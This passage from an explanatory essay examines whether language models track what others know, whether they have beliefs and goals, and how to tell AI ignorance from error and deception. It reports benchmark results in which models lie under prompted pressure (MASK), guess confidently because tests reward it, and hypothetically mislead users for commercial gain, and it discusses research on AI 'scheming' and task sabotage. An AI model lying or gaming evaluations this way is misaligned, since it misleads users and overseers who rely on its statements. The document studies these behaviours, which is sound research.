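High scores on the awareness question are weak evidence that a model tracks what a character knows. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that tends to answer "no" would do very well. The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 91.8% on this question, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. It seems unlikely that the smaller model was better at working out what people can see. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the character knows the fact, because a model could predict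 her behaviour in those stories from the facts alone. That makes sense for the question about behaviour, but it leaves the awareness question without a control in which the correct answer is "yes".

The third question has the opposite problem. A model that calls anything involving mould or snakes unreasonable will score close to zero, regardless of what it infers about Mary's knowledge. Gu and colleagues tried several wordings of the question on three strong models, and no score rose above 30%. This makes it unlikely that one bad wording caused the low scores, but it doesn't rule out a general tendency to call anything dangerous unreasonable.

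Advising the models to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose only from 67.0% to 68.9%. But when the researchers included the model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt, it got 96.9% of the behaviour questions and 84.1% of the judgements right. So Claude could infer what followed from Mary's ignorance, but often didn't until the prompt mentioned it. GPT-4o's behaviour predictions also improved, to 82.8%, but it still got only 42.2% of the judgements right, so it had trouble using the information for judgements even when it was in the prompt.

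Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, examined how much researchers can close the gap between recognising someone's ignorance and predicting their behaviour in three small models. The models may be unable to reason from one to the other, or they may be able to but often don't. Llama 3.1 8B recognised that the person was unaware in 99.4% of the stories but predicted behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder raised this to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with a few steps of training on an answered question from a related story, just before the test, raised it to 69.7%.

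Showing the model the answered question as an example, without any training, worked nearly as well for behaviour (66.0%). But its score for judgements fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught it to take Mary's ignorance into account, both scores should have improved. It may instead have learned what kind of answer the behaviour question required.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests understate what models can do with help, but they don't claim that the models already had all the knowledge they needed. Some of the difficulty remained even with help. On a different test, of how people's mental states change over several scenes, examples raised Llama's score from 19.7% to only 32.6%, compared with about 13% for guessing.

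### Partners who need the information

In these stories, the model only comments on a character, whereas a participant who notices that someone lacks a fact can also decide whether to tell them. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues introduced a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular proposal by revealing facts about the options. The best facts to reveal depend on what the listener wants and already knows, so a good persuader asks about these first.

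People did 11% better than o1-preview at persuading a listener when they had to work out what the listener knew and wanted. When the game gave the persuader this information, o1-preview did better than people. The model could therefore plan well with the information but was weaker at getting it. The study tested one model from 2024, so the size of the difference may not hold for later ones.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, has models control agents in a simulated house. In each of its 300 tasks, two or more agents have to arrange objects together. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object should go on, while another has to put it there. The agents succeed if everything is in the right state at the end. The researchers then ask each agent what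 another agent knows, such as what state that other agent thinks the fridge is in.

The researchers kept a task only if the agents completed it when all private information was revealed to everyone, so the models could manage the physical side. The next table shows the average percentage of attempts in which the agents completed the task, and the average percentage in which they correctly answered the questions about one another. The last row averages all seven models in the study.

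| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: answered | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| All seven models | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the hard tasks, the models correctly answered questions about what their partners knew far more often than they completed the tasks, and none completed any task on all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues take this as evidence that models can often report what partners know without being able to act on it.

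The gap doesn't appear in the standard set, where the seven models did about as well at completing tasks as at answering questions, and the two Gemini models did better at completing tasks. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that current models had failed to complete, which partly explains the low completion rates. The researchers didn't select for hard questions, and the models did better on the questions in the hard set than on those in the standard set. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers choose.

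The percentages also imply that only about 40 tasks from each set went into these results. Three of the models have missing attempts, which the researchers counted as failures. The main results include no scores for people, so it's hard to know how well a human team would do with so few messages.

The agents' errors are better evidence than the averages. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with managing who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet was right only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent opened a fridge but never told the agents who needed to know. A third agent wasted two messages asking a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. The last mistake might be poor planning, but the first two are hard to explain unless the agent failed to act on what its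 partners didn't know.

### Memorised stories, small changes and prompts

Sceptics say that models succeed because they have seen similar stories. SimpleToM offers some support for this. Three strong models judged behaviour better when the story involved a misleading container, as the popcorn story does, than in most other situations. But memory can't explain everything that models get right. Prakash and colleagues changed a model's answers by altering what it had stored about the current story. Memory can also cause failures. A model that answers "chocolate" when the bag is transparent may be giving the answer that was correct in a similar story with an opaque bag.

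Ullman argued that failures on small changes should count for more than a high average. If a model answers that someone believes the label on a transparent bag, it has not accounted for what the person can see, so its success with the opaque bag is poor evidence that it did so there. Models may still do so in some cases, and results for GPT-3.5 don't show what later models do. To answer the objection for a new model, researchers can change what the character can see in many stories and check that the answers change only when they should.

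Scores also depend on how researchers run a test. Llama 3.1 8B judged behaviour correctly in 54.6% of the SimpleToM stories when Gu and colleagues tested it, but in 26.2% when Saxena and colleagues did. A difference of ten or twenty points between two models therefore means little if different teams tested them.

A model's best score with a good prompt can reasonably be taken to show what it is capable of, and Claude's improvement after the reminder is good evidence that it could predict what an unaware person would do. But a reminder also makes the task easier. The question "Is Mary aware of the mould?" identifies both the person and the fact she might be missing, so the model only has to decide whether she could have learned it. When asked what Mary will do, the model has to identify her knowledge as relevant and then keep the mould from affecting its prediction. An agent in the simulated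 house must also work out which partner needs a fact and send it in time.

Gu and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that has read complaints about a banned growth hormone in a restaurant's burgers. Its user, a professional athlete, eats there regularly. If asked whether the athlete knows about the hormone, the assistant might correctly say no. But nobody is likely to ask, and if the assistant assumes he has read the same complaints, it will expect him to refuse the burger and see no reason to warn him.

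## Whether AI systems have goals and beliefs at all

If an assistant doesn't warn the athlete about his burger, a person can easily say that it wants to help him, knows about the growth hormone, and doesn't realise that he has never heard of it. Here the person is the observer and the assistant is the target. But the description may be just a figure of speech, like saying that a car doesn't want to start, and philosophers disagree about what would make it true.

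### Predicting a machine by its reasons

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict what it does by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, a person playing against a chess computer can treat it as a rational player that wants to win, and so expect it to protect its queen, without knowing anything about its program. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that Dennett thought the stance succeeds by finding real patterns in what a system does, so he did not regard these states as useful fictions.

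Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains this kind of view with two definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Each definition depends on the other, so an observer can't attribute a desire to a machine without also assuming something about what it believes.

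*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, includes a dialogue with a character called Alfred, who doesn't care whether a self-driving car *knows* that there is a pedestrian in the road, as long as it changes course when the detector beeps. The other speaker replies that one could treat a human driver the same way. This is a good reply to someone who objects only that talk of knowledge is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the car knows anything.

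Critics of Dennett's view usually object that it is too generous because it attributes beliefs even to a chess computer. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people can put into words, and the model can combine them and act on them. So a language model may resemble a person more than a chess computer does, even if an observer can take the intentional stance towards all three.

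Realists such as Jerry Fodor think that having beliefs takes more than behaving predictably. Fodor held that a belief is a relation to an internal representation that causes behaviour and has parts the system can recombine. On this view, a machine could act just like a believer and have no beliefs. Some realists also include more of human psychology in the definition. Shevlin cites an account on which people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when evidence contradicts them, and hold them more strongly over time. Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

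Other theories are easier for machines to satisfy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses David Lewis's proposal that beliefs and desires are whatever states make our everyday generalisations about them true, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. Language agents are programs that use a language model to pursue goals. Developers design these agents' written goals and plans to work in roughly this way, so Lewis's theory seems to imply that the agents can have beliefs and desires.

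Shevlin suggests that the right definition of belief depends on why someone is asking. The light-sensitive cells in vertebrate eyes work differently from those in insect eyes, so someone who defined vision by the vertebrate cells would conclude that insects can't see. Similarly, a psychologist who studies people may want a definition of belief that fits only people, while someone comparing people with machines needs a broader one. An observer who wants to predict what an assistant will do has little reason to use a definition that requires it to feel bad when it meets contrary evidence.

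### Whether the behaviour is stable enough

Attributing goals to a system helps an observer only if the goals last long enough for the observer to predict something from them. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a small change in a question's wording can greatly change how a language model behaves. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies.

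Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent. If someone asks a model to play chess, the resulting agent wants to win and has no interest in poetry, but the agent in another conversation may want to write a poem. Or perhaps the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and gives different answers because it doesn't always say what it believes.

If the first reply is right and every conversation is a new agent, then what a model wanted during a test is weaker evidence of what it will want when someone else uses it. The second reply is hard to test because almost any answer might please somebody. As with the aliens in the mazes, an observer can always find some goal that fits. It would be better evidence for the second reply if a model changed its answer when the researchers changed only what the user seemed to want to hear.

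Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of planning in a study of games by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had first played the responder. GPT-4's offers did not change in this way, but it asked for a smaller share as the responder if it had first played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider these results suggestive but not decisive. The models may have been acting on what they had learned about the other role, or following a pattern in how people write about fairness.

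*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that the behaviour of language models offers too little evidence to identify their beliefs, noting that the models only produce text and do no long-term planning. The point about planning applies less well to newer agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes AI agents that form and evaluate plans and set their own subgoals. Researchers now have more behaviour to observe, but many combinations of beliefs and goals could still explain any single action.

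### Looking inside for beliefs

Researchers have much better access to the inside of a language model than to a partner's beliefs about where the grape is. They can read the model's *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a text, and its *weights*, the longer-lasting numbers set by training. But it is difficult to work out what these numbers represent.

One method uses a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts some fact from a model's activations alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could then predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

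A probe might succeed by reconstructing the board from a record of the moves, even if the model itself never used the board's layout. To test this, the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board. The model's next moves changed to suit the altered board, so it must have been using the layout. When trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, the model did equally well on games that began with the fourth, so it had not just memorised games.

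A model can represent a claim without believing it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to know both what claim a model is representing and what attitude it has towards that claim. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A model that represents a war starting may believe that it has happened, have it as a goal, or be supposing it to see what would follow.

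Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a *thought log*, which would list a system's most relevant attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move. No current method can produce such a log reliably. Some methods find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but don't show how the model combines them into claims. A model that reasons in writing produces whole sentences, but these may leave out or misrepresent what led to its answer.

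Chalmers also describes attempts to edit what looks like a belief. Researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would usually make both connections, so the edit had changed something narrower than an ordinary belief.

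Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* On questions the model should be able to answer, what it represents as true should mostly be true.
- *Coherence.* If it represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim should make no difference.
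- *Uniformity.* It should represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on cities also works on plants.
- *Use.* The representation should affect what the model says in the way a belief would.

An earlier study by Herrmann and Levinstein shows why accuracy isn't enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probes did very well, but the sentences were all positive, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, such as how often people make a claim.

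Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and seeing whether the model's choices get worse in the expected way. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers make it represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any current model meets all four standards.

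The accuracy standard begins with a familiar assumption from theory of agency, that the target knows what the observer knows about obvious matters. Without this assumption, researchers could not check whether a probe was reading beliefs correctly. Once a method works on obvious matters, they can use it to look for claims the model gets wrong.

### How goals and beliefs come apart

Evidence that a system has beliefs may show very little about what it wants, and the reverse is also true. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness based on an idea close to Dennett's. A system is directed at a goal to the extent that an observer who assumes it is pursuing that goal can predict what it will do. For a single kind of choice, a simple version is:

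score = average of log₂ P(choice | goal) − log₂(1 ÷ number of options)

The first term measures how well the assumed goal predicts the choices, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts them. With two options, the highest score is 1 and guessing scores 0. The observer assumes whatever level of consistency from 50% to 100% best fits the choices. For a partner who opens the box with the grape nine times in ten, the score for wanting the grape is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53.

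The table applies this calculation to several cases and assumes that the target knows the real state of the world.

| What the target does | Goal the observer assumes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A partner who saw the boxes filled opens the one with the grape 90% of the time | Get the grape | 0.53 |
| A partner who saw nothing opens each box half the time | Get the grape | 0 |
| A partner who always misses a swap opens the one with the carrot 90% of the time | Get the grape | 0 |
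| The same partner | Get the carrot | 0.53 |
| A thermostat always turns the heating on or off correctly | Keep the room at 70 degrees | 1 |

The thermostat gets a perfect score, although temperature is about the only thing it can represent. Chalmers thinks a thermostat has a goal in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind, and that researchers can use this sense to study AI systems without first settling whether those systems have minds. The measure can also identify the wrong goal. The partner who always misses the swap wants the grape as much as the first partner does, but the measure identifies the carrot as the goal unless the observer allows for the false belief.

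Probes and interventions provide good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, and its moves are usually legal, but this isn't evidence that it wants to win. Probing can't easily show whether it has that goal. To train a probe for beliefs about the board, researchers compare the model's activations with the real board. To train one for goals, they would need examples in which they already knew the model's goal, and Chalmers points out that they usually lack such examples.

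Even a perfect probe for a model's beliefs would not by itself reveal the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive. But the probe would help an observer work out the goal. If it showed that a partner believed a grape was in box B, and the partner then opened B, that would be strong evidence that the partner likes grapes.

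Chai and Railton treat representation and goal-directedness as separate dimensions of agency, along with forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting independently. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has several of these to a small degree. They note that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, such as the destination of a driverless taxi, while the agents choose the steps. An observer can therefore often read the main goal from the instructions, but must infer the smaller goals and any that came from training.

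### Whether anything stands behind the role

Some critics think a simpler explanation for all this evidence is that a language model "just" predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that one description of a system doesn't rule out another. For example, a person's sense of temperature involves nerve cells firing, but it also lets the person detect whether it is too hot or cold. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a model may need to keep track of what is true to predict words well. These replies show that word prediction is compatible with belief, but the evidence that models have beliefs has to come from elsewhere.

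Shanahan and colleagues recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role. A user can then say that the character wants to help, much as a reader says that Hamlet wants revenge, without assuming that the model itself wants anything. Shanahan and colleagues avoid strong claims about whether the model has mental states. Shevlin also considers a stronger view, which he calls "mere roleplay", that the model has none.

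Chatbots' claims about themselves give this view some support. Models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they would probably talk about feelings whether or not they had any. In a test by Anthropic, a version of its model Claude ran a vending-machine business and told people that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body. The role it was playing explains this promise better than a real plan would.

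Human role play normally involves an actor whose own beliefs and intentions explain why a character sounds angry. Shevlin asks what explains a model's character if the model has no beliefs or intentions. One answer is that the model combines patterns from many human authors, as in the Surrealists' game where each player adds to a drawing without seeing most of it. He thinks this fits early models, which often drifted between voices. It fits newer assistants less well, because they keep a consistent character while taking in new information and working with other agents.

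His objection is strongest for assistants that act. An assistant playing a helpful character can book a table at a real restaurant, which Hamlet can't do. Something in the system has to keep track of the date and the number of guests, or the booking will be wrong. Someone who thinks the assistant is merely playing a role can deny that these states are beliefs, but an observer who wants to predict the booking will have to describe them much as they would describe beliefs.

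Another question is who or what the beliefs belong to. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that no single mind in the model is responsible for a character's behaviour. It considers the possibility that a model without a mind produces a character that has one. It also considers the philosopher Jonathan Birch's suggestion that the character is a simulation in the *user's* mind.

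If the first possibility is right, a goal that researchers find in one character may be absent from the next character the same model plays, so they need to say whether they are testing the model or the character. The second possibility would explain why a user finds a character so lifelike, but it doesn't easily explain an agent that keeps working while its user is asleep.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Cappelen and Dever's "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe, desire and wonder. Cappelen and Dever reject the idea that ChatGPT is only playing. They argue that people already make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to them, and that traditional theories of mind and language rely too heavily on the human case.

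The critics respond that ChatGPT could mean what it says only if it had communicative intentions, and that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what those would be. The objection is fair because an intention to communicate is itself a goal, and the evidence that AI systems have goals is weaker than the evidence that they have beliefs. For example, a model could represent the capital of France without intending for anyone to learn it.

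### What a system must be able to know

An AI system, like a person, can be ignorant only of something it could know. A thermostat, like a stone, cannot be ignorant about grapes, because no information about grapes could change what it does.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) describes an easy argument that language models have beliefs: they seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A sceptic will reply that an atlas also contains this fact, and nobody thinks that an atlas knows anything. The paper itself then raises a harder problem. A belief is correct only if it is true, but a model that learns to predict text can do its job by continuing a false story with more falsehoods.

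Chalmers answers a similar objection by noting that developers usually give models further training that rewards true answers, and that predicting text well may itself require mostly true beliefs about the world. The reward is imperfect because people may also reward pleasing answers, but it gives at least some sense in which a wrong answer is a mistake.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone who believes something must be able to change their mind in response to strong evidence. A model might seem to fail this condition because its weights usually stay fixed once people start using it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still learn from the text of a conversation, which changes its activations. It may forget what it learned when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

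If a model finished training before an election, it is reasonable to say that it doesn't know who won, provided that it could take in the result from the prompt or a search, represent it, and use it in other answers. One test is to tell the model the result and ask who will now appoint the ministers. If its answer changes to the correct one, the model lacked information that it was able to use. An atlas fails this test because it can't take in the result or use it.

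A wrong answer by itself doesn't show ignorance. Chalmers suggests that a model that gives the same wrong answer however people ask may have a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording, it probably has no stable belief. A model may also have a fact in its weights without activating it in a particular conversation, much as a person may know that a friend is allergic to nuts but not think of it while cooking. In that case, pointing out that the fact is relevant would help more than restating it.

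### What the public believes about chatbots

Most people who attribute minds to chatbots have not examined the models' activations. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's model LaMDA was conscious, after conversations in which its replies described it as having inner thoughts and feelings. Few if any experts agreed, but Shevlin cites two surveys suggesting that many people are at least open to the idea.

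In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds of participants gave a probability above zero that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. This includes anyone who put the chance at only one in a hundred. The Collective Intelligence Project asked a more direct question in a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries. Roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious.

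The survey's organisers thought these judgements came more from behaviour that seemed to adapt, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, than from expressions of empathy. Arabic-speaking participants were more sceptical than others, and southern Europeans were more open.

Both surveys asked about consciousness, so they don't show how many people think chatbots have goals or beliefs, or how literally people mean it when they say so in everyday life. Shevlin distinguishes ironic attributions, such as a reader's sympathy for a character in a novel, from literal ones, such as thinking that a colleague is worried or a dog is anxious. Many users of companion apps may be somewhere in between. He also points out that companies design some chatbots to seem human, with first-person pronouns and emotional language. A user's impression that a chatbot has a mind may therefore be better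 evidence of how it was designed than of whether it has beliefs.

### The comparison with ape language

Researchers can also be too quick to attribute goals and beliefs to AI systems. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with 1970s research on whether apes could learn human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

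In a famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" because she saw water and "bird" because she saw a bird. We can't tell which from a single pair of signs. Similarly, when an AI agent writes that it must hide something, it may have a goal, be playing a role that the prompt suggested, or be repeating a plot turn common in the stories it learned from.

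Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to state their hypotheses clearly, use control conditions and take more care with words such as "wants" and "pretends". Experiments on infants and apes suggest what a good control would look like. If an agent hides something to achieve a goal, it should stop when it learns that hiding no longer serves that goal. If it keeps hiding things in the same way, the goal was probably not the reason.

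Someone who studies AI risk could reply that they and researchers who study ape language are trying to answer different questions. One striking case can't show that apes have language, but one case of an agent sabotaging a task does show that the agent can do it, and a developer may need to act before anyone knows why it happened. This is a good reason to report single cases, but it doesn't justify saying that the agent wanted to cause harm, because the agent may have misunderstood the task.

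The comparison is also imperfect because AI researchers can run experiments that ape researchers could not. Nobody could show Washoe the same swan a thousand times without her remembering the earlier occasions, or change a single word in her past. Researchers can do the equivalent with a language model, and can also alter its activations. In the study of apes, researchers took the sceptics' objections seriously and designed the later experiments with barriers and goggles, which produced better evidence than the early anecdotes or a refusal to ask the question could have.

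### Moral status

Whether an AI system matters morally for its own sake depends partly on what moral status requires. Some accounts ground it in agency. Goldstein and Levinstein note that if a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants, then anything with real desires might be open to harm, though it may also need something more, such as consciousness. Other accounts hold that a system matters only if it can feel something. The evidence in this section bears mainly on the first kind of account. A probe may show that a system represents a fact and uses it, and an experiment may show that it lacked the fact until someone supplied it, but neither result settles whether the system experiences anything. According to Chalmers, the standard view is that current AI systems are not conscious and have no moral status, but he thinks later systems might have both. He suggests that reading those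 systems' thoughts without permission could then violate their privacy, and that people would have to weigh this against the harm that monitoring might prevent.

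## Telling ignorance from error and deception in AI systems

An assistant tells a visitor that a museum is open on Mondays, and the visitor arrives to find it shut. The assistant may have had no information about the opening hours and guessed. It may have relied on an old web page. Or it may have had the right hours and said otherwise because the company that runs the assistant wanted to sell Monday tickets. The visitor reads the same sentence in each case, so the sentence alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The distinction matters because better information would help an assistant that lacks the correct hours, but not one that already has them and says something else.

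### Where information goes missing

An observer can often reconstruct an AI system's access history more fully than a person's, because developers can save every word that goes into the system after training. A fact may be missing for several reasons:

- *It is too recent.* A model trained on text that ends in March has not read about new opening hours in June. It may also be wrong about today's date.
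- *It isn't in the prompt.* The model can't read a file that nobody attached. Agents that work for many hours may also replace their earlier text with a summary, and so lose a fact they once had.
- *Its tools can't reach it.* A search tool may return an old copy of the museum's page, or nothing.
- *Nothing shows whether the setting is real.* Developers train and test models on imitation websites and companies. The model receives text either way, and the text may look the same.

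Uncertainty about the setting can cause the most harm, because it affects how a model interprets every other fact. For example, a model may know exactly what an action will do and still conclude that the action will hurt nobody.

The possible explanations of the museum answer lead to different expectations. In the table, an assistant "believes" a claim if it consistently answers and acts as though the claim were true.

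| Why the assistant said "open" | If someone asks again with nothing at stake | If someone shows it the correct hours |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't know and guessed | The answer varies, or it admits doubt | It says "closed" |
| It believed an old page | It keeps saying "open" | It says "closed", if it trusts the new source more |
| It knew, but wanted to sell a ticket | It says "closed" | It still says "open" to customers |

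### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues explain why language models often guess when a person could simply say "I don't know." Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their argument implies that a model trained only to predict text will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

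Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of AI systems discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so it scores higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points:

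- A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline to answer.
- A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of the company's 2025 models on short factual questions. The o4-mini model declined only 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Anyone counting only right answers would prefer o4-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that scoring caused the guessing.

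A confident false answer is weak evidence that a model believes what it says, and weaker evidence that it is lying. Asking again can help reveal a guess. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. But a model can also make the same guess every time, like someone who always calls heads, so a consistent answer doesn't guarantee that the model believes it.

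### Honesty and accuracy

Some tests that developers present as measures of honesty actually measure how much a model knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls a model *accurate* if what it believes is true, and *honest* if what it says matches what it believes. An assistant that has read only a museum's outdated page and says that the museum opens on Mondays is honest but inaccurate.

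One definition of a lie is a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. By this definition, an assistant that wrongly believes the museum is open would be lying if it said "closed" to keep a visitor away, even though the statement is true.

The benchmark has about 1,500 examples. In each, a prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers disagree or the model says it doesn't know, they record that it has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie.

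This design holds the model's information fixed and changes only what it has reason to say. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that claim new evidence, because a model might reasonably change its beliefs in response. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one type of prompt in the benchmark that gives the model certain facts in private instructions and encourages it to tell the user something else. This type controls information especially well because the researchers already know that the model received the facts, so they don't need neutral questions.

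Ten models from early 2025 or before lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None was clearly honest in more than 46% of examples. In the remaining examples, the models avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Hand checks of 150 examples agreed with the automatic scoring 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

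Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60). The lower honesty may come partly from how the benchmark counts lies. Larger models gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict, and a model with no belief about a question can't be counted as lying about it. It would be fairer to compare models only on questions where each has a consistent belief. Ren and colleagues do this when they test whether models that value honesty lie less, and they found that such models do.

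The benchmark builds the intention to mislead into its examples instead of testing for it separately. A model might write a false press statement because it treats the request as a writing exercise. The researchers left out obvious fiction and role play to reduce this problem.

### Asking a model whether it lied

Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked it about its earlier answers. Its reports of having lied agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time, excluding cases where it had been evasive. This supports the labels but doesn't show that GPT-4o knew its statements were false when it made them, because it could have noticed this on rereading them, as any well-informed reader could.

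In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can report on its internal state when it can't infer that state by rereading the text. He added a concept to the model's activations, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that a model's report can reflect what is happening inside it, but that a missing report is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

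### What counts as deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception by belief and intent. A system deceives someone about a claim if three things are true:

1. The system intentionally causes the person to believe the claim.
2. The claim is false.
3. The system does not itself believe the claim.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through behaviour, so that the definitions can apply to machines. Roughly, a system believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. It intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for acting. One test is whether it would act differently if the effect were going to happen anyway. If the assistant would stop saying "open" to visitors who already believed this, then it had been saying so to convince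 them.

An assistant that trusts an old page is not deceptive by this definition, because it believes what it says. An assistant that sends a visitor an old photograph of Monday crowds may be deceptive without saying anything false. MASK would not count this case, because it covers only explicit falsehoods.

The definition also covers some ignorant assistants. Suppose the assistant has no idea which days the museum is open, but says it opens on Mondays because it wants the visitor to believe this and buy a ticket. It doesn't believe the claim, so if the museum is closed on Mondays, it has deceived the visitor. MASK would record no belief and therefore no lie. Showing that a system didn't know something doesn't rule out deception, because an observer also has to ask why it spoke as if it knew.

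### Supplying the missing fact

An observer who suspects that a system lacked a fact can supply the fact and see whether the system acts differently. For the museum, the test would go like this:

1. Check the assistant's access history to make sure that the correct hours had not reached it.
2. Write down what each explanation predicts. An assistant that was ignorant or mistaken should now say "closed", while one that was lying to sell tickets should still say "open".
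3. Go back to the point just before the answer and add the correct hours. Leave everything else as it was, including the pressure to sell tickets.
4. Prepare a second version with an equally prominent fact that shouldn't matter, such as the café's menu.
5. Check that the assistant took in the new fact, for example by asking about it in a separate copy of the conversation.
6. Run every version many times and compare the results.

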